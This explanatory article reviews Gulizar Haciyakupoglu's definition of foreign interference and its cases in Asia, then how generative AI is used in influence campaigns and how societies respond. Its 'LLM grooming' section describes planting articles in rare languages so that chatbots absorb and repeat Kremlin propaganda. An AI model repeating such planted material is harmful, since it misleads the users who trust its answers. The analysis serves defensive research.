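# Gulizar Haciyakupoglu on generative AI in foreign influence campaigns and how to respond

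## Haciyakupoglu's work and her concept of foreign interference

Gulizar Haciyakupoglu is a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), where she holds a fellowship in the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS). She studies influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape what an audience believes or does, usually by people who hide their involvement. Much of her work concerns foreign interference in Asian politics. Her main publications on foreign interference predate the wide use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) and describe campaigns that people ran largely by hand. Governments and researchers have since been asking how much generative AI changes these campaigns.

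### Career and writings

Haciyakupoglu holds a master's degree in political communication from the University of Sheffield and a doctorate in communications and new media from the National University of Singapore. She worked as a sales manager at IBM Turkey before her academic career, according to her profile at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Her RSIS staff page, *Dr Gulizar Haciyakupoglu*, lists disinformation campaigns, trust in cyberspace, online activism and online advocacy of gender equality among her fields.

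Her earlier articles dealt mostly with domestic politics. One examined trust in social media during Turkey's Gezi protests (2015), and another examined the "fake news" label in Malaysia's elections (2018). In 2019 she and her CENS colleague Benjamin Ang published a chapter on China's information operations against Taiwan. Two policy reports followed in spring 2020: *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, by Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues, and a companion on countermeasures. She wrote about Taiwan again in *China's Political Warfare in Taiwan*, a chapter with Michael Raska, a military scholar at RSIS, in Weissmann, Nilsson and colleagues' *Hybrid Warfare* (2021).

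Haciyakupoglu has co-written one article on AI, a December 2024 piece on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that show people saying or doing things they did not. She has also co-edited, but not written, conference reports that cover AI in foreign influence campaigns. These reports summarise DRUMS, the annual CENS conference on "distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears". In *CENS DRUMS 2023 Event Report*, which Haciyakupoglu did not edit, Hemrajani, Tan and colleagues (2024) warn that the text is the rapporteurs' and editors' interpretation of the proceedings and that participants did not approve it. A claim in a DRUMS report is therefore a secondhand account of what a speaker said, and is not evidence of what Haciyakupoglu thinks.

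### Interference and open influence

Muhammad Faizal, Haciyakupoglu, Ang, Dymples Leong, Jennifer Yang Hui and Teo Yi-Ling jointly define foreign interference in the *Cases* report. Under their definition, a foreign entity, whether a state or not, interferes when it acts with hostile intent and sets out "deliberately, covertly and deceptively" to disrupt another state's politics and policies. The conditions are joined by "and", so on a plain reading an act must meet all of them.

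Foreign influence is the wider term, and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman and colleagues do not regard it as bad in itself. All states, including Singapore, try to influence other states' policies in their own favour. One form of foreign influence is soft power, the ability to shape other people's preferences through attraction rather than coercion. The authors take this idea from the political scientist Joseph Nye, and its instruments in their account include public diplomacy, development aid, films, trade and open ties with universities.

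In the report, "information operations" means using communication to persuade an audience and shape its attitudes. The term is neutral and covers foreign-owned television channels, openly placed advertisements, signed opinion pieces and public statements by foreign officials, all of which most states tolerate. For hostile operations, the report uses the Singapore government's phrase "hostile information campaigns". The organisers of these campaigns spread false or slanted material, work through proxies, or run automated and fake accounts that pose as local people voicing their opinions.

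Concealment is the main difference between the two kinds. A foreigner may publish a harsh commentary in a local newspaper under a real name. If a hostile organisation publishes the same text under a fake persona, an invented identity presented as a real citizen, that is interference, even if every sentence is true. The technique is also weak evidence of interference, since companies use micro-targeting to sell shoes. A relationship can also change over time, as when an honest exchange programme becomes a tool of interference because its sponsor uses the friendships it built to sway policy covertly.

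Hostile intent is the weak part of the definition. Investigators can sometimes prove that an account is fake or that a payment was secret, but they usually have to infer the motive from conduct, and governments have their own reasons to infer a hostile one. The authors report activists' fears that states will use accusations of interference as a pretext to act against domestic critics. They also warn that applying the label too freely can harm trade and diplomacy and make citizens think their free speech is being curbed. They describe their definitions as fluid and expect each state to draw its own red lines.

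### Six types of interference

The report sorts its cases by tactic, and counts Australia as part of the region:

- Covert funding or coercion of politicians, officials, business people and academics. In 2017 Singapore expelled Huang Jing, a professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. The authorities accused him of working with foreign intelligence operatives to sway the country's foreign policy and public opinion.

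- Covert funding of non-governmental organisations. An Australian council for the "peaceful reunification of China" presented itself as non-governmental until investigations linked it to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party's agency for influence work.

- Covert funding of educational institutions. The example is a loose fit, because the money was no secret: critics accuse Confucius Institutes, which China's education ministry funded, of steering discussion at Australian universities away from sensitive subjects.

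- Covert funding of media. In 1964 the businessman Aw Kow took a loan from officials of a communist intelligence service in Hong Kong to found the *Eastern Sun*, a Singapore daily, and agreed that the paper would follow the lenders' principles.

- Cyberattacks. The authors' main example is French, the theft and leak of data from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign. For an Asian one, Haciyakupoglu and Raska cite Howard Jyan, a Taiwanese cybersecurity official, who held that groups with Chinese support were probably behind most attacks on the island.

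- Hostile information campaigns. During a 2018 dispute with Malaysia over sea and air boundaries, Singapore's government noticed a "curious" rise in critical comments from anonymous accounts.

The evidence for these cases is very uneven. Aw admitted the arrangement, and the newspaper closed. The 2018 comments show only that many anonymous people criticised Singapore at a tense moment. Either a foreign agency or annoyed Malaysians could have caused such a rise in criticism. The authors mark some other cases as unproven, including China's charge that foreign governments incited the Hong Kong protests.

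### China's operations against Taiwan before generative AI

The two Taiwan chapters cover one long campaign rather than single cases. The first, written with Ang, is "Civilians in the Information Operations Battlefront". Ang, Jayakumar and Vasu (2019) placed it in *Drums* among the chapters on how actors employ falsehoods. The second describes in detail the methods in use between Taiwan's 2018 local elections and its 2020 national elections.

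Haciyakupoglu and Raska divide political warfare into four channels, following a NATO research centre. Diplomatic pressure led airlines such as Qantas to change how they refer to Taiwan on their websites. The legal channel includes China's anti-secession act, which provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan breaks away. The economic channel includes 31 measures that made it easier for Taiwanese people to study, work and invest in China. The information channel covers espionage, the media, disinformation and cyberattacks.

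Nearly all of this involves local intermediaries. According to press reports cited in the chapter, Chinese officials asked Taiwanese business people in China to attend study sessions on Xi Jinping's Taiwan policy, and at least five Taiwanese media groups took money from mainland authorities for coverage. The chapter also cites allegations that a pro-unification party spread its message through temples, charities and farmers' marketing groups. Many of these claims are allegations, and the chapter nearly always labels them as such.

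A story might start on a content farm (a website that mass-produces cheap articles), spread to Facebook pages and end up in a newspaper or on television, because some Taiwanese journalists took material from social media without checking it. Each step made the story more visible and perhaps more believable. For instance, some Taiwanese outlets ran reports from the Chinese military's social media sites about Chinese air and naval patrols.

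People posted most of the propaganda by hand. A 2017 study by Monaco, which the chapter relies on, found manual propaganda more prominent than bots, and some of the bots it found belonged to domestic campaigns. When members of Diba, a Chinese online forum, flooded President Tsai Ing-wen's Facebook page, other researchers found heavy coordination but no fully automated accounts. Manual operations also left traces. The journalist Paul Huang investigated a Facebook fan page for Han Kuo-yu, a mayoral candidate in 2018, and matched the names of three of its six administrators to LinkedIn profiles. A stock phrase in two of those profiles led him to 249 similar ones. Many used portraits cropped from decades-old graduation pictures and claimed the same employer and university.

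In their chapter, Haciyakupoglu and Raska cite Ma Ying-han, a major general in Taiwan's cyber command, who argued that "artificially intelligent editing robots" were gradually replacing China's paid commentators. They do not endorse the claim, and they leave open whether the use of bots would grow. They give as much attention to the cheaper tactic of buying existing accounts, which may earn more trust than new fake accounts because they have a real posting history.

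Civilians blur the line between foreign and domestic influence. Some Taiwanese favour unification and have every right to argue for it. Others share misleading posts about a politician they dislike without knowing where the posts came from. Opposition groups fought pension reform for their own reasons while Chinese disinformation also attacked it. An investigator who finds a false story spreading often cannot tell whether Beijing organised it, amplified it or merely benefited from it. Even perfect detection of fake accounts would not solve this problem, because many of the accounts are real.

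### A hard case: the Malaysian posts of 2025

Singapore's general election of May 2025 produced a dispute in which the speakers were easy to identify. Faisal Manap of the opposition Workers' Party was standing in Tampines, where Malays make up nearly a quarter of the population, the highest share in the country, according to NTU's *Singapore election* (2025). On 24 April, Iskandar Abdul Samad, treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party PAS, publicly praised Faisal and hoped for his success. Mohamed Sukri Omar, a PAS youth leader, shared a post by Zulfikar bin Mohamad Shariff, an Australian who had given up Singapore citizenship. The post accused Malay-Muslim members of Singapore's parliament of failing their community.

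A day later, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025) announced that the government had ordered Meta to block the posts for users in Singapore. The government said the posts interfered in domestic politics and urged people to vote by race and religion. Iskandar replied that he had been writing for Malaysians, according to The Vibes' *PAS leader denies attempt to interfere in Singapore's 2025 General Election* (2025). PAS at first called the posts personal views. But in October, after a minister had raised the matter in parliament, the party's secretary-general, Takiyuddin Hassan (2025), defended them as "ordinary cross-border commentary" in *Singapore, stop blaming neighbours and address your own problems*.

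The posts came from foreigners, and the 2020 definition covers non-state actors of any kind, so it does not matter whether the two politicians spoke for PAS or for themselves. The posts were not covert. The politicians posted as themselves, and the ministry's April statement alleged neither secret money nor false identities. Zulfikar's Facebook account carried another name, "Zai Nal", but the ministry did not base its case on that or point to any deception.

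Intent is harder to establish. According to The Star's *‘Unacceptable’ for foreign entities to tell Singaporeans how to vote*, the ministry asked in October why PAS members had made the comments at all if, as the party now held, these were unlikely to sway Singaporeans. That is a fair point about the wish to influence, though Iskandar denied having one. To show hostility as well, the ministry cited the appeal to religion and its view that an Islamist party from abroad "cannot have Singapore's best interests at heart", but the second ground is weak for readers who do not share that view of PAS. As evidence of disruption, the government cited further similar posts and a potential to fracture racial harmony, which is more a forecast of harm than a record of it.

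So the posts fail the test because they were neither covert nor deceptive, and the other conditions are partly in dispute. Singapore did not need to meet that test, because it acted under its Parliamentary Elections Act, which forbids foreigners to publish online election advertising, even openly. Such advertising means anything that one can reasonably regard as intended to help or hurt a party or candidate. The government could therefore be right about the law while using the word "interfere" more broadly than the six authors define it.

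Their own report is inconsistent on the same point, however. It lists public statements by foreign officials among the things most states tolerate, yet its cases include a Chinese ambassador who also spoke openly, telling a crowd in Kuala Lumpur in 2015 that China would "not sit idly by" if anyone infringed the rights of its citizens and businesses. The report's allowance for national red lines can accommodate both episodes, but if each state may count open speech as interference, covertness is only a common feature of interference and not a condition for it.

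The rule PAS proposed has a larger gap. Takiyuddin Hassan objected to calling online remarks "interference" when they come without "funding, actions, coordination or directives". The 2020 definition requires neither money nor orders, and it treats coordination as an aggravating factor rather than a condition. Under the PAS rule, a foreigner who posed as a Tampines voter to stir up hatred, acting alone and without pay or instructions, could pass as a commentator, but the 2020 definition would count this as interference.

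## What generative AI changes, and how much of the alarm is justified

Haciyakupoglu does not appear to have published her own assessment of AI in foreign influence campaigns. The closest material is in two of the RSIS DRUMS reports she co-edited, *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024* (2025) and *DRUMS 2025* (2026). The speakers in these reports do not all agree.

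### Four changes in how campaigns work

The most obvious change is volume. Content farms used to need writers, or had to copy the same text from site to site, which made the copies easy to find. An operator can now have a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, rewrite a real news article with a slant. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, uses LLMs to rewrite or translate articles from mainstream media and posts them on websites that pose as local news outlets. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, counts more than 200 sites that CopyCop set up in 2025. The operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published articles. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, told the 2024 conference that AI had sharply cut the staff needed for a Russian network of this kind and had removed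 the cost of keeping people in the target country.

AI also makes it easier to localise a message, that is, to fit it to the language, culture and grievances of a particular audience. This used to take native speakers, or machine translation that readers could often spot. China-linked actors used AI to write long anti-American articles in Spanish and placed them in mainstream Latin American outlets, as Hanhijärvi reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki. But participants in a 2024 DRUMS discussion thought that a foreign campaign in Indonesia would need a detailed understanding of the country's politics as well as its language.

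Fake personas once needed stolen photographs. The LinkedIn profiles that Paul Huang found in Taiwan used cropped graduation portraits, and an investigator can sometimes trace a stolen picture to its source. A generated face has no source. Before the 2024 US elections Spamouflage, a large pro-China network, used one AI-made face both as the profile picture of a supposed American on X and as the narrator of videos about divisive American issues. Many of its presenters had lips that did not match the sound. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) also covers generated profile pictures, and treats them as an improvement to existing methods rather than a new kind of campaign. (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

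Finally, bots now write posts and answer other users, whereas ten years ago they mostly amplified what people had written, according to participants in a 2025 DRUMS discussion. The operators of Sneer Review, which probably originated in China, used ChatGPT to write short posts in English, Chinese and Urdu as well as the comments underneath, so one person could stage a whole discussion. X accounts using the same tactic later argued both for and against China, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect a contractor with several clients.

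It is uncertain how far this automation has gone. Doowan Lee of the analytics company EdgeTheory told the 2024 conference that a single programmer had built and run Green Cicada, a network of 3,054 fake accounts on X. Lee also said that within three months these accounts were getting the most engagement on the platform, but RSIS gives no figures, and the claim is hard to believe without them. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles individual users and writes messages for each of them. Hanhijärvi accepts that the technology can hold adaptive conversations in real time. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy read the GoLaxy leak as a sign of ambition, and by November 2025 had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one it describes.

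### LLM grooming

In 2025, Ben Schultz, lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, described LLM grooming, in which an operator plants articles online so that chatbots will repeat them. Schultz said that Kremlin-controlled websites publish articles in less common languages, such as Gaelic and Māori, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pick these up and present them as legitimate search results. Such languages are useful because they have few other pages on the same subject, so the chatbot has little else to draw on. He said the network behind these sites was expanding from Europe to other countries, including Singapore.

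The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of more than 200 websites that publishes thousands of articles a day. Its pages have little appeal for human readers, so Hanhijärvi infers that the network writes them for web crawlers, but concedes that this is difficult to prove.

An article can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a live web search while it answers a question. Hanhijärvi treats chatbots' citations of Pravda sites as a sign that the network has manipulated training data, but a live search could produce the same citations. Better evidence about training came in April 2026 from an audit summarised on DFRLab's *Technology & Innovation* page. It found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, and further signs that LLMs had absorbed it. Neither finding shows how often ordinary users see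 this material. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says only that LLMs "occasionally" link to material from foreign operations.

Singapore may be a fairly easy target. Kokil Jaidka of the National University of Singapore presented a study at DRUMS 2024 comparing ChatGPT with Google News. For Singapore news, Google News returned 2 relevant results out of 23 and ChatGPT returned none. People who used English-language chatbots still found them more credible and less biased. The figures are for 2024 chatbots, but a planted article is most likely to succeed where local coverage is thin and users still trust the answer.

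### Was content what held campaigns back?

The case for alarm rests on four linked claims: AI makes content cheaper to produce, that cost was what held campaigns back, more content wins more attention, and attention changes minds.

The claim about cost is easy to accept. The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025 and linked 147 of them to AI, according to Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*. The article puts the rise in AI-linked incidents at 259% on the year before, which implies about 41 in 2024. It also says that the scale of AI interference "nearly tripled", which does not fit that percentage, and some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI. But an increase is plausible, and people without state backing can use the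 tools too. Surachanee Sriyai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute said at DRUMS 2025 that neither government used AI in that year's border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, but that non-state actors did. For example, they made a fake image of a Cambodian spokesperson being overly friendly with the politician Hun Sen.

It is much less clear that a lack of content was holding influence campaigns back. Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist in Munich, argued in 2025 that how material spreads matters more than the sophistication of the AI behind it. In Udupa's account, party workers join trusted WhatsApp groups and post as members of the community. Others feel obliged to agree or pass the message on, especially if it comes from a senior relative. A crude fake can do well in such a group if it fits a story the group already believes.

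Udupa was talking about extreme speech and political campaigning in general. A foreign agency has a harder job because it is not in the family chat. It needs local people to carry its message, as China did in Taiwan before generative AI. Akin Unver of Ozyegin University said at DRUMS 2024 that foreign interference rarely works without local collaborators. In the discussion after the 2025 keynote, participants described a shift from mining social media for vulnerable groups to recruiting influencers inside the target audience. An LLM can write an influencer's script, but the agency must still spend years building a following or pay to use someone else's.

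For small operators, however, staff and translation were real obstacles. In 2016, producing CopyCop's websites would have required a newsroom. AI therefore probably does more to increase the number of campaigns than to improve the ones that already had money and local partners.

### Does more content win more attention?

Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, used the 2025 keynote to describe "AI-first actors", groups that build their operations around generative AI from the start and that he considers well resourced and technically able. Even so, much AI-generated propaganda is slop, or mass-produced, low-quality content, and Watts suggested that engagement with each item may be falling as a result. The volume of slop also affects rival propagandists. Storm-1516, a Russian group, spent a long time on its fabricated whistleblower videos, and work that slow now risks going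 unnoticed among so much other content.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reach a similar conclusion from nine case studies of publicly documented operations. They looked at who ran each operation, how it behaved and what it posted, and found that AI had helped the operations produce more content, faster, but that quality stayed low. Judging by visible engagement, the operations still had limited reach among real users. Falsos Amigos, for example, ran 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that recycled articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in several languages, and some of its pictures still carried the CGTN logo.

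In the Hybrid CoE paper, Hanhijärvi also found that most AI-assisted campaigns linked to China or Russia had failed to attract much of an organic audience. The paper combined desk research with an expert workshop and used material collected up to September 2025. It is only partly independent confirmation, because Hanhijärvi relies heavily on published investigations by technology companies and research firms, including Graphika.

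A more careful operation came to light in August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with an address in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to those experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another text mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine had translated "traffic-light coalition" from a Slavic language but left the word for "traffic light" untranslated.

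AI played a supporting part. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute and replies to real Substack users, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The articles did not come from OpenAI's models, though another company's model could have helped with some of them. The posts typically got few views, but related Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads. That rating means the campaign was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. So a credible front did not bring a large audience either, at least in its first year and a half.

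Some operations did get substantial numbers:

- Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, collected 120 million views on more than 4,500 videos, or roughly 27,000 each. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount this because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But many people watch videos without commenting.

- Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, had only 13 accounts on TikTok when researchers first noticed it there. Their videos had 3 million views before the platform demoted them, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

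- CopyCop's posts drew minimal engagement, yet the French agency VIGINUM judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. The two findings can both be true if journalists and officials spread a story further than the original post did.

The measurements of reach also have problems. Farooq (2024), in *Content Warfare*, asked how OpenAI could be confident that earlier operations had found no substantial audience when those operations had posted on X, Telegram, Facebook and other sites that OpenAI does not run. Researchers can also study only the campaigns they catch, so clumsy ones that leave a prompt in the headline are surely over-represented. It is reasonable to conclude that the typical exposed campaign reaches few people, but less safe to assume the same of the best campaigns.

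### Does attention change minds?

Graham Brookie, the head of DFRLab, told the 2024 conference that AI in that year's elections had been "pervasive, but not persuasive". Brookie knew of no case in which generative AI had definitively changed a result, and partly credited resilient institutions for this. That standard is hard to meet, because an election result has many causes and a campaign could move a few thousand votes without leaving proof. Brookie's explanation implies that countries with weaker institutions may fare worse.

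In 2024, Samantha Bradshaw of American University gave two further reasons for calm. Experiments suggested that people still wrote more persuasive disinformation than AI did, and most misinformation reached small audiences that were already partisan or conspiratorial. The first reason has probably weakened more than the second, because models have improved a great deal since those experiments. Harris Zainul of ISIS Malaysia likewise thought foreign campaigns were unlikely to change minds but might harden existing beliefs.

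But a campaign can succeed without changing minds. During the 2024 US election, Brookie saw a shift from broad influence towards influencing what particular people do, for instance by urging them not to vote. Someone who already dislikes both candidates needs little persuasion to stay at home.

Watts said that AI audio had been more effective than other formats, and it takes less training data and computing power to make. People tend not to fall for an imitation of someone they know well. They are more easily fooled during a calamity, when information conflicts, or when they listen alone and have nobody to check with. By this reasoning, a fake voice message from an unfamiliar local official during a flood is more worrying than a poor fake video of a prime minister.

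### Two cases from Singapore

In February 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that hundreds of AI-generated Chinese-language videos on YouTube were targeting Singapore and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to Malay Mail (2026), CNA analysed nearly 300 clips over three weeks and traced the videos to more than 30 channels. Seven in ten attacked Wong. South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*, which carries the same CNA report, describes invented stories about threats to Wong's leadership and infighting among Singapore's politicians.

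The use of AI is the best-established part of the case. The videos had collected millions of views since late 2025, more than in most of Graphika's cases. But a view count does not show how many viewers were Singaporeans or whether they believed what they saw. Mandarin speakers in Malaysia, Taiwan or Canada could account for much of the total.

Foreign origin is harder to establish. YouTube closed the channels under its rules against spam, scams and deceptive practices, which apply equally to state agencies and to people seeking advertising money. The use of Mandarin does not prove foreign origin, because many Singaporeans speak it. Shadow Play used a similar format, but anyone with a text-to-speech program can produce it. Under the 2020 definition of interference, the videos would qualify only if a foreign entity made them with hostile intent, which neither their format nor their removal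 proves. Similar videos have continued to appear. In April 2026, Channel 8 News covered deepfake videos of the Chinese businessman Jack Ma that spread misinformation about Singapore, according to NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026).

The general election of May 2025 offers weaker evidence. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) reports that CNA found 73 AI-generated political videos posted between 15 and 19 April and considered 11 of them potentially problematic. The most widely circulated one, with more than 70,000 plays, showed an AI-made portrait of Wong with a Thai voiceover and a caption correctly saying that parliament had been dissolved. Thai is an unusual choice for reaching Singaporean voters, so the play count is little evidence of influence on the election.

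There were also suspicions about fake accounts in that election, but the videos do not show that any commenter was fake. Even a proven fake account could belong to a foreign agency, a local partisan or a marketing firm, and one person with a few phones could run several without AI. Suspicion that an account is fake is not evidence of reach, AI use or foreign origin, each of which must be shown separately.

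Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore reported at DRUMS 2025 that one in three survey respondents had regularly come across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to the vote. Soon offered three possible reasons why the share was not higher: campaigners may have shown restraint, the law may have deterred them, or some fakes may have been so realistic that voters did not notice them. If the last explanation is right, surveys of this kind would not capture the most realistic fakes.

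### What low reach leaves open

The sceptics' evidence mostly covers single campaigns over short periods. Brookie, who coined the sceptical phrase, also warned that generative AI was deepening an existing lack of trust. The Soufan Center similarly writes of a "crisis of authenticity and trust". On this view, fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because people who see enough of them may start to doubt real recordings. A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as AI.

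Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, said in 2025 that synthetic media threatened to overwhelm manual fact-checking. Participants in another session noted that AI was making it harder to tell state operations from grassroots activity. Investigators in Taiwan had this difficulty before generative AI.

Campaigns may also improve. Odessa Journal's *AI helps Russian and Chinese troll networks improve quality and multilingual reach* describes a GBHackers study of fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The study found that operators were using AI to raise quality and add languages rather than just to post more, which fits poorly with Graphika's description of campaign content as slop. Speakers at DRUMS 2024 expected AI agents to run whole campaigns once an operator assigned the task, writing the content, opening the accounts and spreading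 the material. The data behind the Graphika and Hybrid CoE findings end in 2025, so they don't show how well the agents of 2026 do this. OpenAI regards the Burke Institute's infrastructure as more significant than its audience, because the operators could have expanded that infrastructure over time.

The reply about better campaigns is easier to check than the one about trust, since investigators can look for larger audiences and fewer obvious mistakes. The claim about trust is plausible but much less well supported. Trust was already low in many countries before ChatGPT, and a general decline would not show that AI was the cause. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same people over several years whether they believe genuine recordings, and compare those who see a lot of AI-made content with those who see little.

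## Responses through resilience, cooperation across sectors and coordination in Asia

Most of Haciyakupoglu's policy proposals date from 2018 to 2020 and deal with false news, social media and foreign interference in general. Only the deepfake article addresses generative AI, and it is mostly about consent and sexual abuse.

### Proposals before and after generative AI

RSIS's *Countering Fake News* (Haciyakupoglu, Hui and colleagues, 2018) surveyed government initiatives at a time when many states were drafting laws to hold technology companies and individuals responsible for false news. The authors thought it too early to judge those laws and wanted governments to combine them with other measures. They recommended that officials work with industry, non-governmental groups and regional forums before an election, and have a communications plan and fact-checkers for a crisis. Over the long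 term, they wanted governments to teach media literacy, encourage responsible sharing and define what technology companies must do.

Haciyakupoglu's chapter *Social Media, Disruption and Disinformation* (2019) treats resilience as a long-term objective. She proposes a "multipronged approach" that changes with politics, society and technology. This approach can extend to generative AI, although the chapter does not predict it.

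RSIS's *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference* (2020), a companion to the *Cases* report by the same six authors, sets out a procedure for governments. A government works out what the adversary wants, assesses its own vulnerabilities, sets goals for its response and forms a task force before countering specific tactics "where necessary". The report also warns governments not to mistake a foreigner's legitimate activity for interference. The order of the steps suits AI-generated content quite well. A government that discovers 200 machine-written websites with hardly any readers might reasonably decide to leave them alone.

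*Singapore Battles Against Deepfakes, Consent, and Digital Harms in the AI Age* (Haciyakupoglu and Rao, 2024), an article for The Diplomat, begins with a case at the Singapore Sports School, where students had made and shared deepfake nudes of female classmates. Soon afterwards, news broke that more than 100 public servants, including five ministers, had received extortion emails with compromising deepfakes. The article mentions election fakes in India, Indonesia and the United States, but gives much more space to the harm that sexual deepfakes do to women and girls.

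The two authors want a wider debate about the duties of AI developers and of people who sell deepfake services. They also call for better detection, government action where companies face no enforceable rules, regular cyber-awareness training, and police who can handle victims' reports sensitively. Lessons about consent may stop a schoolboy from making a deepfake, but they will not deter a foreign agency. Developers' duties and detection apply whoever makes the fake, as does the advice that officials who receive an extortion email should report it and not reply or pay.

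### Resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand manipulation and keep functioning when some of it gets through. *Conceptual and methodological approaches in societal resilience research* (2024) reviewed more than 150 articles and found that most define resilience more narrowly, as the skills and resources people have to recognise and counter disinformation. The wider meaning is more useful for AI because fakes are getting harder to recognise. A voter who cannot tell whether a recording is genuine can still wait for a second source, and a trusted election office can still correct a false message about polling hours.

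Media literacy classes teach people to check a claim before they share it. Fact-checkers give them something to check it against, and trusted institutions make them more likely to accept a correction. Some organisations also "pre-bunk", warning people about a false story before they meet it. According to RSIS, Angie Drobnic Holan described a related method to the 2025 DRUMS conference, in which the Ukrainian fact-checker VoxCheck files individual falsehoods under larger narratives, such as the idea that Ukraine is not a real state. These narratives change much more slowly than the individual claims, which an AI model can reword many times.

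Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre brings together analysts and communication specialists from several agencies, according to its adviser Darius Buta. The government rates information attacks on a ten-point scale and may ignore those that score two or three, since a reply could spread the claim further. After a plane crash in Vilnius, the Pravda network falsely claimed that the plane had been carrying ammunition for Ukraine, and Lithuanian agencies coordinated a rebuttal.

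The main objection to these measures is that they do not reach enough people. Harris Zainul, who considers resilience more important than other countermeasures for Malaysia, conceded at DRUMS 2024 that media literacy and fact-checking are hard to scale, fund through non-governmental groups and target at the most vulnerable. Pieter Pandie of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies, an Indonesian think tank, cited a national survey in which 96.7% of respondents had never attended a digital literacy programme.

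According to RSIS's summary, participants at the same conference noted that a fact-checking label may make readers distrust accurate material from the same source. Summer Chen, who founded the Taiwanese organisation FactLink, said in 2025 that a false story can continue to affect people emotionally after fact-checkers have disproved it. Chen therefore recommended that officials address the fear behind a rumour as well as the facts.

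Chew Han Ei of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies reported that trust in digital technology rises quickly as people acquire basic digital literacy, but may fall among IT professionals, who are more sceptical. Teaching beginners should therefore increase trust the most. But people who trust technology more are not necessarily better at spotting fakes, and the professionals' doubts may be justified.

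Even so, resilience is the only response that does not depend on identifying who is behind a campaign, which investigators in Taiwan often could not do. Checking a story before sharing it protects a person equally well whether the story came from Beijing, a local party or someone trying to earn advertising money.

### Cooperation between sectors

Haciyakupoglu and Rao call for a "whole-of-society approach", a phrase also common at DRUMS. Governments, platforms, media, researchers and civil society would divide the work, because each sees only part of a campaign. A platform can see who controls an account, while a local journalist is more likely to notice that a supposed Singaporean gets the name of a housing estate wrong.

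In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts using ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the US presidential campaign. It drew on Microsoft's threat reports and concluded that the operation was probably linked to Iran. Cooperation can also help people check messages in private chats, where outside researchers see very little. Checkmate, a community-led service in Singapore, lets people on WhatsApp and Telegram forward dubious messages for volunteers and professional fact-checkers to check.

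Generative AI has increased the number of companies that need to take part in the response. In 2018, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues wrote about laws aimed at firms that distribute content, such as Facebook, Twitter and Google. Haciyakupoglu and Rao add those who build the tools, including open-source developers, start-ups and the makers of deepfake apps. They recognise that small firms may lack the means and motivation to build in safeguards. If one company's model has safeguards, a determined operator can switch to another that lacks them.

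A company can also end voluntary cooperation whenever it chooses. At DRUMS in November 2024, Priyanka Bhalla of Meta described the company's work with a network of 100 certified fact-checkers. Two months later Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States. Lithuania's crisis centre had to work hard to persuade Facebook to remove even part of a false story about transit to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory that borders Lithuania.

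Governments can compel platforms instead. Paolo Cesarini of the European Digital Media Observatory pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which provides for penalties and independent audits, though he still considered voluntary cooperation essential. Since January 2025, Malaysia has required platforms with more than eight million users in the country to hold a licence. The conditions include regular risk assessments, safety reports every six months and a local moderation team. Harris Zainul noted concerns that such rules could lead to government overreach, and a platform that depends on a licence may well remove lawful criticism to keep it.

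Speakers disagreed about whether governments should go beyond defence. Doowan Lee argued that defence alone would be futile against generative AI and that democracies should use AI to expand their own strategic communication. Benjamin Loh of Monash University Malaysia warned against "ethical cyber troopers", online commentators who use deceptive tactics for a supposedly good cause. The two positions are compatible if governments publish under their own names. A ministry can use AI to translate its rebuttal into six languages, but if it invents citizens to spread the rebuttal, it copies the deception it condemns and gives people good reason to distrust it.

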